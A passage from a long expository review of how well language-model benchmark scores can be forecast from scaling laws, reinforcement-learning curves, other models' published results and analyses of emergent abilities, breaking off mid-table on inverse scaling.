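The MMLU forecast is the most accurate in the table, but Bhagia and colleagues used a different version of the test from the one behind the scores developers usually advertise. They measured which answer text the model gave the highest probability. In the usual version, the model is given all four answers and must respond with a letter. Models cannot do this reliably until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder that stops at 1.3 billion would have given almost no information about that score. Bhagia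 and colleagues also left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because the ladder models did not improve steadily on them.

### Why the studies disagree

Later papers disagree on whether benchmark scores are predictable. Much of the disagreement comes from which benchmarks they include, how far they extrapolate and whether the training recipe stays the same.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) shows most clearly how much the choice of benchmarks matters. Gadre and colleagues had started with 46 benchmarks and kept the 17 on which a model with only 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues re-examined all 46 and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

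Both results can be right. Gadre and colleagues reasonably left out benchmarks on which small models were guessing, because guesses contain no trend to fit. But this means their accuracy figures apply only to abilities that small models already have. The 39% also depends on a strict definition. Lourie and colleagues counted a benchmark as predictable if its scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They excluded steep S-shaped curves, which are hard to extrapolate, but a developer with larger test models might still have been able to forecast them.

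The distance of the extrapolation explains much of the more optimistic result from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy adjusted for guessing. If Q is 40% and α is 0.2, ten times the compute raises it to 56%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 69%. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

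In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how the accuracy of a forecast depends on the gap in compute between the target model and the smaller ones used to predict it. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with many saved checkpoints, and tried to predict how often the one trained with the most compute would solve GSM8K problems. In each test, they hid all checkpoints above a certain amount of compute, fitted a formula to the rest and measured the error. The forecasts were useful when the fit included checkpoints with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller checkpoints, the errors grew and the constants in the formula became unstable.

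The error levelled off at about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate. For a model that solves 5% of problems, that means a forecast of roughly 3.7% or 6.7%. Schaeffer and colleagues used only 128 GSM8K problems and one old family of models, so the hundredfold limit is not a general rule. Still, OpenAI's and Meta's forecasts extended far beyond that limit.

According to Zhao and Ren's *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), long extrapolations fail partly because actual learning curves bend away from a single power law, and a narrow range of small runs contains little information about the bend. A formula flexible enough to describe the bend will also fit the noise in those runs, and extrapolation then magnifies that noise.

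A forecast made partway through training has to extrapolate less. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the score histories of 144 open training runs. The network uses a new model's scores from the first 20% of training to predict the rest. Its average error across 66 benchmarks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss into accuracy, even though those curves used the model's actual future loss. This method can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it cannot produce a forecast before training begins.

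The table orders the studies by how far they extrapolate. The second column compares the target model with the run or checkpoint that used the most compute among those available for the forecast.

| Study | Target's compute | What it predicted | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | up to 5 times | 66 benchmarks, during training | 2.0 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues | up to 6.7 times | 12 benchmarks | 2.0 points |
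| Gadre and colleagues | about 24 times | average of 17 benchmarks | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues | about 80 and 200 times | 8 benchmarks | 3.8 and 4.2 points |

Distance may also explain why two studies favor different methods. When Krajewski and colleagues compared their direct formula with two forecasts that go through the loss, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average and the others by 4.4 and 4.7. Bhagia and colleagues had found that going through the loss worked better for MMLU and HellaSwag, but their largest ladder model used only about a third of the compute of Krajewski's largest fitted runs. When small models score close to chance, the loss probably contains information that the scores do not. Once the small models have reached the steep part of the curve, going through the loss mainly adds error.

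No formula is best on every benchmark, and the best one can differ even between similar ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compared several ways to extrapolate the scores of one model, OLMo-3-7B, during its training. On ARC-Challenge, a fit based on the loss had a typical error of 13 points, while one based on more detailed measures of the model's token predictions had an error of 2 points. On the closely related ARC-Easy, the loss-based fit was almost exact, while the fit based on detailed measures was off by 5 points.

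The third difference is the training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues kept theirs fixed and warn that their constants may not apply to another. Lourie and colleagues show how much changing the training data can matter. They used CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation, to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but lower than C4 models with the same loss on computer code. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in Gadre's experiments but improved smoothly in another team's, which used different models and a different number of answer options.

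Hu and colleagues saw the same problem with logistic curves, which had about four times as much error on new model families as on repeat runs of familiar ones.

Keeping the recipe fixed is hard because a small model may need different settings from a large one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They found no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Larger models did well with a wider range of settings, as 28% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 134 million parameters, compared with 8% at 4 million. A team that tests only a few combinations may therefore train its small models badly and wrongly conclude that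 small models are unpredictable.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

All of these studies predict the performance of models that have only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2023 this was often enough to predict how the finished model would perform. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after the further training that turned it into a chat assistant. That changed with reasoning models, because much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. In this stage the model attempts problems, and training makes attempts that earn a reward, such as those with a correct final answer, more likely.

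Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large study of whether its results are predictable. They used this formula for the share of problems solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the model's success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain, and B sets how steeply the rate rises. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). The model reaches 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 20,000 and 58% after 100,000.

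Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued training to 100,000. The results followed the predicted curve closely. The forecast also worked for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three repeat runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 2 percentage points in either direction.

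The ceiling depends on the recipe, sometimes on minor details of it. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling of one recipe rose from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that looked better early in training had lower ceilings and fell behind later. A forecast based on one recipe is therefore little help in predicting results after a developer finds a better one.

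These extrapolations also cover only a doubling or tripling of compute, while Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. The forecasts assume a fixed starting model, but a new generation usually starts from a better one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) addresses this with a joint formula for pretraining and reinforcement learning. It tested the formula by predicting all runs of one model size from runs of the other sizes. The largest of those models had 680 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

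Another limitation is that Khatri and colleagues predicted success on 1,000 problems held back from the training collection, not on a separate benchmark. In their main run, scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose along with success on these problems. But in runs that used fewer problems per training step, benchmark scores stopped improving while success on the held-back problems kept rising.

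The gap is wider for other subjects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and coding, one improved and the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues also found that scaling formulas for reinforcement learning were more reliable for some training data and test subjects than for others.

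The problem also occurs outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found accurate formulas for programs that learn to play the game Craftax, but also found that no single straight line on logarithmic axes held throughout training. Nobody has published a reinforcement learning forecast that reaches as far as the pretraining forecasts for GPT-4 or Llama 3 and covers a broad set of benchmarks.

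### What outsiders can learn from private forecasts

Developers don't publish most of their own forecasts, but outsiders can estimate how precise those forecasts are likely to be from the errors that open studies report. If errors are normally distributed, the standard error is about 1.25 times the average absolute error. Krajewski and colleagues' average absolute error of 2.0 points then implies a 95% prediction interval of about 5 points either side of the forecast, and Bhagia and colleagues' average of 4.2 points implies about 10. Even the wider interval would have missed the actual ARC-Challenge score, so a normal distribution may understate the chance of a large error.

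Few studies test these intervals. Hu and colleagues did, and their 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores. Outsiders can run similar tests on open models, since Gadre's and Krajewski's teams have released their results. Such tests can show whether a particular benchmark tends to improve smoothly with scale, at least for one training recipe.

An outsider cannot use this work to calculate the residual of a new commercial model against its developer's forecast. That requires the forecast, or at least the small models' scores and the large model's compute, which OpenAI kept secret for GPT-4.

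Published forecasts are probably also more accurate than typical ones, because developers choose which forecasts to describe and have more reason to describe the successes. OpenAI's graph for one group of coding problems and Meta's for one science benchmark show that accurate long-range forecasts are possible, but not how often the same teams' forecasts were wrong.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and that it hoped other developers would do the same. For the predictions to be useful to outsiders, developers would have to publish them along with the actual scores, including the predictions that turned out wrong. A developer that considers its predictions too sensitive to release before training could publish a cryptographic hash of the prediction file at that point and release the file itself with the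 model. Anyone could then confirm that the developer had not changed the predictions after seeing the results.

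## Predicting a new model from other developers' models

Outsiders rarely have a developer's small-scale results, but they can forecast a new model's score from models that other developers have already released. They fit a curve that relates published scores to training compute, release date, or a measure of general ability calculated from other benchmarks, then read the new model's predicted score off the curve. An outsider may know a model's compute or release date before anyone tests it. A measure of general ability requires some test results, so it can only predict the model's scores on the remaining benchmarks.

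### Scores and training compute

An early attempt, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), used models from a single developer. Lukas Finnveden related the scores of eight GPT-3 models to their loss, then extended the trend to larger models with both straight lines and S-shaped curves. He expected the straight lines to reach scores above 90% too early on most benchmarks, and thought the S-curves were more likely to be too low than too high. Eight models were too few to show which kind of curve was more accurate, because the bend in an S-curve is hard to locate until many results lie beyond it.

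David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) uses more models, covering 11 architectures and 36 model sizes across five orders of magnitude of compute. It analyzes scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks that includes a harder subset called BIG-Bench Hard.

Models trained with the same compute can differ in quality, as Gopher and Chinchilla did. To compare models from different developers, Owen estimated each model's loss from its size and data, then calculated how much compute a model with the optimal balance of size and data would have needed to reach that loss. He fitted an S-curve relating this "scaled compute" to benchmark scores.

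To back-test the method, Owen hid the results of the models with the most scaled compute, fitted the curve to the others and predicted the hidden scores. For a whole suite of tasks, predictions across one order of magnitude of compute were off by 6 percentage points on average. The error grew with the gap in compute, and the method worked poorly when all the models in the fit had low scores.

Single tasks were much harder to predict. The full 2024 version of Owen's paper gives an average error of 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks over the same tenfold range. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but a minority of very bad forecasts, especially on multiple-choice tasks, raised the average.

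### What averaging removes

A forecast for one task can be wrong for reasons that affect every task or for reasons peculiar to that task. If a developer has found a better training method, the new model will probably beat its forecast everywhere. If the training data happen to include many chess games, it will beat the forecast only on chess. When the task-specific errors are independent, the typical error of a forecast for the average of n tasks is:

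error = √(s² + u²/n)

Here s is the shared error and u is the task-specific error. The table uses invented values of 5 points for s and 17 for u.

| Number of tasks | Task-specific error | Shared error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The totals for 1 and 25 tasks are close to Owen's 18 and 6 points, although other combinations of errors could produce the same figures. Adding tasks shrinks the task-specific error towards zero, but the total cannot fall below 5 points because the shared error shifts every score in the same direction.

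In this example, the shared error accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the forecast for a suite of 25 tasks, but only 8% for one task. If a model beats its forecast for the suite, the most likely explanation is therefore a general improvement. A surprise of the same size on one task probably reflects something about that task.

### Extracting a few factors from many benchmarks

The biggest problem with using compute is that some developers get much more out of it than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this by predicting difficult benchmarks from a model's scores on simpler ones. Their method has five steps:

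1. Collect scores. Ruan and colleagues used 77 open models from 21 families and eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.
2. Reduce the eight scores to a few factors. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first factor was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. Together the three explained about 97%.
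3. Relate the factors to compute within each family. The first factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but at different rates. Ten times the compute raised it by 0.52 for Meta's Llama 2 models and by only 0.13 for Meta's older OPT models.
4. Fit an S-curve from the factors to the target benchmark, using weaker models from all families together.
5. Calculate a stronger model's factors from its scores on the common benchmarks, and use the curve to predict its score on the target.

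The curve has this form:

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three factors, and σ is the logistic function, which capability indices also use. The other constants come from the fit. The formula doesn't use compute as an input, so it works for models whose developers don't disclose it.

Ruan and colleagues made the curves easier to read by converting the combined factors into the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to perform equally well. On a word-unscrambling task, their curve predicts 11% accuracy at 10²³ FLOP of Llama 2 compute, 47% at 10²⁴ and 87% at 10²⁵.

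They tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers described as emergent. For word unscrambling and Persian questions, they fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 models with more. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level and removed GSM8K from the common benchmarks because it also tests arithmetic. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily than an ordinary average.

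| Task | Error using compute | Error using factors |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 points | 6 points |
| Persian questions | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

The factors cut the error by roughly half or more on every task. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well, which is stronger evidence than a back-test because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit those results.

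The method also worked on AgentBench, where models carry out tasks over many steps. A curve fitted to weaker models predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 to within about 1.5 points. But two models are a small test, and both came out before reasoning models.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) applied a similar method to newer models. Its table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks but has only 23% of the possible scores. Using two factors gave the best predictions of hidden scores, with a median error of about 4.6 points.

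They also simulated the release of 27 reasoning-era models, using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, they counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 30 scores, revealing ten automatically makes a third of the errors zero, so the 2.6-point figure understates the error on the unknown scores.

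### Forecasting agents from release dates

The factor method cannot forecast the score of a model that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods for forecasting such scores. Each starts from either scaled compute or release date. Some predict the benchmark score directly, and others first predict a measure of general ability and convert it into a score.

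They tried two measures of general ability. One was the first factor from a principal component analysis, as in Ruan's method. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings have no ceiling and are available for most public models, but a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

The back-tests used 38 models, sorted by release date into four equal groups. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The table shows root-mean-square errors on six benchmarks, counting only models that were at the frontier.

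| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the first factor | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date predicted performance better than compute in both two-step methods, probably because it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. The differences are uncertain because there are few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months.

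Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo, because the data it needs were available for nearly all leading models. They used it to forecast January 2026 scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the hacking benchmark Cybench, and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert.

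An agent's score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and running budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale's simple agent software and 62% with the best public software. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple and highly optimised agents, except on RE-Bench, where they had results only from lightly optimised agents.

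The table compares their forecasts with results that Epoch AI collected for the end of 2025. For the simple agent, it also uses Epoch AI's own test of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, optimised agent | 87% | 80.9% | −6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | 54% | 77% | +23 points |
| Cybench, optimised agent | 66% | 82% | +16 points |
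| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | +0.40 |

The forecast for optimised agents on SWE-bench Verified was good. The Cybench residual is about 1.7 times the 9.5-point back-test error, which is large but not extraordinary for a forecast made almost a year ahead. The RE-Bench forecast was clearly less accurate. The best score was about 0.61 at the end of 2024, and the actual gain from there was more than four times the predicted gain. The median human forecaster in a survey did much better on RE-Bench, with a forecast of 1.1, but slightly worse on Cybench.

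Two of these comparisons are imperfect. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI greatly improved its agent software in February 2026 and retested key models, so the 77% may partly reflect better software, though this is unlikely to explain all of the 23-point gap.

A more important cause is probably the arrival of reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to older kinds of models, and warned that the forecasts could be too low if models learned to make better use of extra computation while answering. The simple-agent forecast explicitly left out such techniques, but by the end of 2025 many leading models used them.

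Their forecasts of when agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified show the same pattern. They forecast March 2026 for optimised agents, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. That was nearly right, since Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists Claude Mythos at 93.9% alongside models from April 2026. They forecast January 2028 for simple agents, but Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple program, by 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, so simple agents passed 90% at least 16 months early.

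### The best score for a given amount of compute

These methods predict a typical score for a given input, or the score of a frontier model. In *Prescriptive Scaling*, the February 2026 study of several thousand models, Zhang and colleagues instead estimated an upper boundary for scores at each level of pretraining compute. They set the boundary so that 98% of models with the same compute score at or below it, because using the single best score would have made it depend too much on outliers.

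The boundary is an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, fitted to minimize a total penalty based on each model's distance from the curve. At the same distance, a model above the curve adds 49 times as much penalty as one below it (the weights are 0.98 and 0.02), so about 2% of the models end up above the curve. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundary was 83% on IFEval (which tests whether models follow instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark.

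To see whether the boundary moved, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods from 2022 to March 2025, fitted the boundary to each period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. More new models than expected exceeded it on MATH and, to a lesser extent, IFEval. The results were similar for 2,400 additional open models released up to March 2026. The main exceptions were again on MATH, where the boundary rose mostly for models with a lot of compute.

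These tests compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered. They show that the relationship between compute and the best scores was fairly stable over a few months, but they don't show that the curve can predict a model with far more compute. Knowing the compute also helped less than one might expect, since the S-curve's average penalty on later models was only about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute.

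A second analysis used model size instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of this change may come from longer training. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, and training it on 15 trillion takes 15 times as much. Better post-training probably matters too, especially in mathematics, where models without it scored far below the boundary.

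### When the new model is better than all the others

A model that sets a record is often stronger than every model in the data, which makes its score harder to predict, even for methods that use part of the benchmark itself. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods for estimating a full benchmark score from 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks that each had complete results for at least 84 models.

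The simplest method reports the percentage of the 50 questions that the model answers correctly. Other methods also use earlier models' results to estimate how performance on the chosen questions relates to the full score. When Zhang, Dorner and Hardt selected the earlier and new models at random from the same group, a regression on 50 random questions reduced the average error by 37% compared with the simple percentage.

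They then used weaker models to predict the strongest ones. None of the existing methods consistently beat the simple percentage, because the relationships learned from the weaker models did not hold for the strongest ones. If every earlier model failed the same 100 difficult questions, their results contain no information about which of those questions a better model will solve, or how its success on those questions relates to its success on easier ones.

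Zhang, Dorner and Hardt introduced a method that corrects its predictions using the new model's answers to the 50 questions. It did consistently better than the simple percentage of those questions answered correctly, but the gains were modest and shrank for models unlike the earlier ones. The simple percentage is not very precise, with a standard error of about 7 points on 50 random questions for a model that answers 60% of all questions correctly.

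### Weaknesses of public data

The most obvious weakness of these forecasts is that developers of most leading models no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders must estimate it or use release dates instead. Compute figures also usually cover only pretraining, but two models with identical pretraining can perform very differently if one received more reinforcement learning.

Better algorithms let a new model get more ability from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models predicts scores that are too low. A forecast based on release date accounts for this only if algorithms keep improving at their past rate. The rapid rise in mathematics scores shows how much that rate can vary between subjects.

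Training aimed at a benchmark raises the score more than it raises general ability. Epoch AI notes that many developers optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified. If older models had less of this training, a new one can beat its forecast without being better at other software work. Zhang and colleagues looked for a related problem, contamination, where test questions leak into the training data. They checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME mathematics contest did better on it than their scores on an older mathematics benchmark predicted. The difference was positive but could easily have arisen by chance, though a modest effect remains possible.

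Models in the same family share data and methods, so their forecast errors tend to be similar. Ruan's 77 models come from 21 families, or about 3.7 models each. If errors within a family have a correlation of 0.8, the 77 models provide about as much information as 24 independent ones (77 / (1 + 2.7 × 0.8)). Treating them as 77 independent observations would make the prediction interval too narrow.

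The lack of independent families can also make a back-test look too accurate. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) used machine learning to predict BIG-Bench results and found that accurate forecasts tended to be for models or tasks with a close relative in the training data. Overestimates were common among the bad forecasts. A fairer test removes whole families from the fit. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical model that allows for differences between families.

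### Choosing a baseline

Compute is a good starting point for predicting a model's score on a whole suite if the developer has disclosed it and the new model uses no more than about ten times as much as the largest model in the fit. Owen's average error of 6 points is a reasonable guide to the prediction's accuracy if training methods have not changed much. If compute is unknown, the best alternative is to predict general ability from the release date and convert it into a score.

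The same two-step method works for a single benchmark before the model's release, but with a wider interval. Once a few of the model's other scores are public, the factor method is usually more accurate, but its residual only shows whether a score is surprising given the model's general ability. If a model does far better than expected on every benchmark, its factors will be high, so the factor method will predict a high score on the next benchmark too, and the residual may be close to zero. Checking whether the general ability is itself surprising requires a forecast made before release.

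For a single task, the factor method is again the best choice if the data include similar tasks and models. Without them, a forecast from compute is often too vague to be useful. If the errors were normally distributed, Owen's average error of 18 points would imply an 80% interval of about 29 points either side, so a forecast of 50% would have an interval from 21% to 79%. Testing the model on the task is then much more informative. If the full test is too expensive, a random sample of its questions can give an estimate. For a model stronger than all earlier ones, the plain percentage correct on that sample is safer than most methods that adjust it using older models.

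## Why some abilities appear without warning

All of the forecasts described so far extend a trend. When every small model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extend, so a larger model's success can come as a surprise. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many of these sudden improvements are real changes in the models and how many result from how the tasks are scored.

### Abilities that jumped with scale

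*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which models scored near chance over a wide range of compute, then well above chance once compute increased further. The compute required varied a lot. GPT-3 models could add three-digit numbers from about 2 × 10²² FLOP, but needed 3 × 10²³ to add four- or five-digit numbers. Gopher beat chance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, only at its largest size, with 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

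Scores that stay flat as models grow can wrongly suggest that further scaling won't help. On Word in Context, a test of whether models can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it scored well above chance.

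The scale at which an ability appears also differs between model families. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two larger models, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, did not. They suggest better training data and architecture as possible reasons. A threshold seen in one family is therefore only a rough guide to the threshold in another.

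### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰.

| Success rate per step | Average number of wrong steps | Success rate on the whole task |
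|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 54% |

The model improves steadily at the individual steps, but its score on the whole task rises from almost zero to more than half. Real errors are not independent, so the formula is only an approximation.

A small test can make the jump look even sharper. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it will usually look as if it cannot do the task.

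Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens were wrong in each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines the jumps that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The paper also reports creating jumps in image-recognition models by giving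 credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

### What the scoring argument leaves out

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the all-or-nothing outcome is often the one that matters for practical and policy decisions. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a 20-step cyberattack that fails at step 18 may do little damage. If a model's success rate at such an attack rises from 1% to 54%, the danger has increased sharply, even if its success rate on each step improved smoothly.

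Smooth progress on the individual steps makes a jump in whole-task success easier to forecast, but the per-step forecast has to be very accurate. If someone predicts 95% success per step on a 20-step task and the actual figure is 97%, they will forecast 36% success on the whole task instead of 54%.

Some jumps remain even when researchers use finer scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined MMLU and C-Eval, a similar benchmark in Chinese, using the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. Both measures still improved abruptly once the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues found jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a probability-based score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had themselves warned that their results did not rule out real emergent abilities.

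### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A model's multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It answers correctly if each wrong option gets 20%, but incorrectly if one of them gets 50%. Forecasting the right answer's probability is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

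In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much predictability is lost when a model's raw probabilities are converted into benchmark scores, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. They started with the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the right answer, out of all possible continuations of the text. On ARC-Challenge, this number correlated above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. They then divided the right answer's probability by the total for the listed options, so the score also depended on the probabilities of the wrong answers. The share of questions with such a strong correlation fell to about 40%. Converting the result to right-or-wrong accuracy lowered the correlations further.

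The Brier score removed the visible jumps in LaMDA's results, but a smooth curve can still be hard to predict. The score did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options.

Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either option's probability was close to the right answer's, so a forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which may help with forecasting. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

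### Opposing trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and divided its questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models did on them. They used a continuous score based on the probability of the correct answer.

As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled at first, so the overall score barely changed. The score rose sharply from about the point where performance on the easiest questions began to rise again.

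One of the hard questions is where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average probability of only 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". A model may have to learn which way heat flows, and so favor the wrong answer, before it learns to take the "doesn't" into account.

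The pattern on easy questions is harder to explain. Wu and Lo suggest double descent, a known effect in which a neural network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. But "easy" only means that small models favoured the right option, which they may have done by luck. One question in the easiest group asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Better models might lose that advantage before they learn the facts.

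### Curves that reverse

As models get larger, the score for a whole task sometimes falls before it rises. In Hindsight Neglect, an entry in a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, the model must say whether someone was right to take a bet. It should judge the bet by its expected value, not its outcome. In the examples it sees first, good bets win and bad bets lose, so it can learn the wrong rule, that a bet was right if it won. In the test questions, expected value and outcome conflict, for example when someone wins a bet with terrible odds.

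*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports the accuracy of four PaLM models on this task. The table compares the task with Redefine, another from the contest.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
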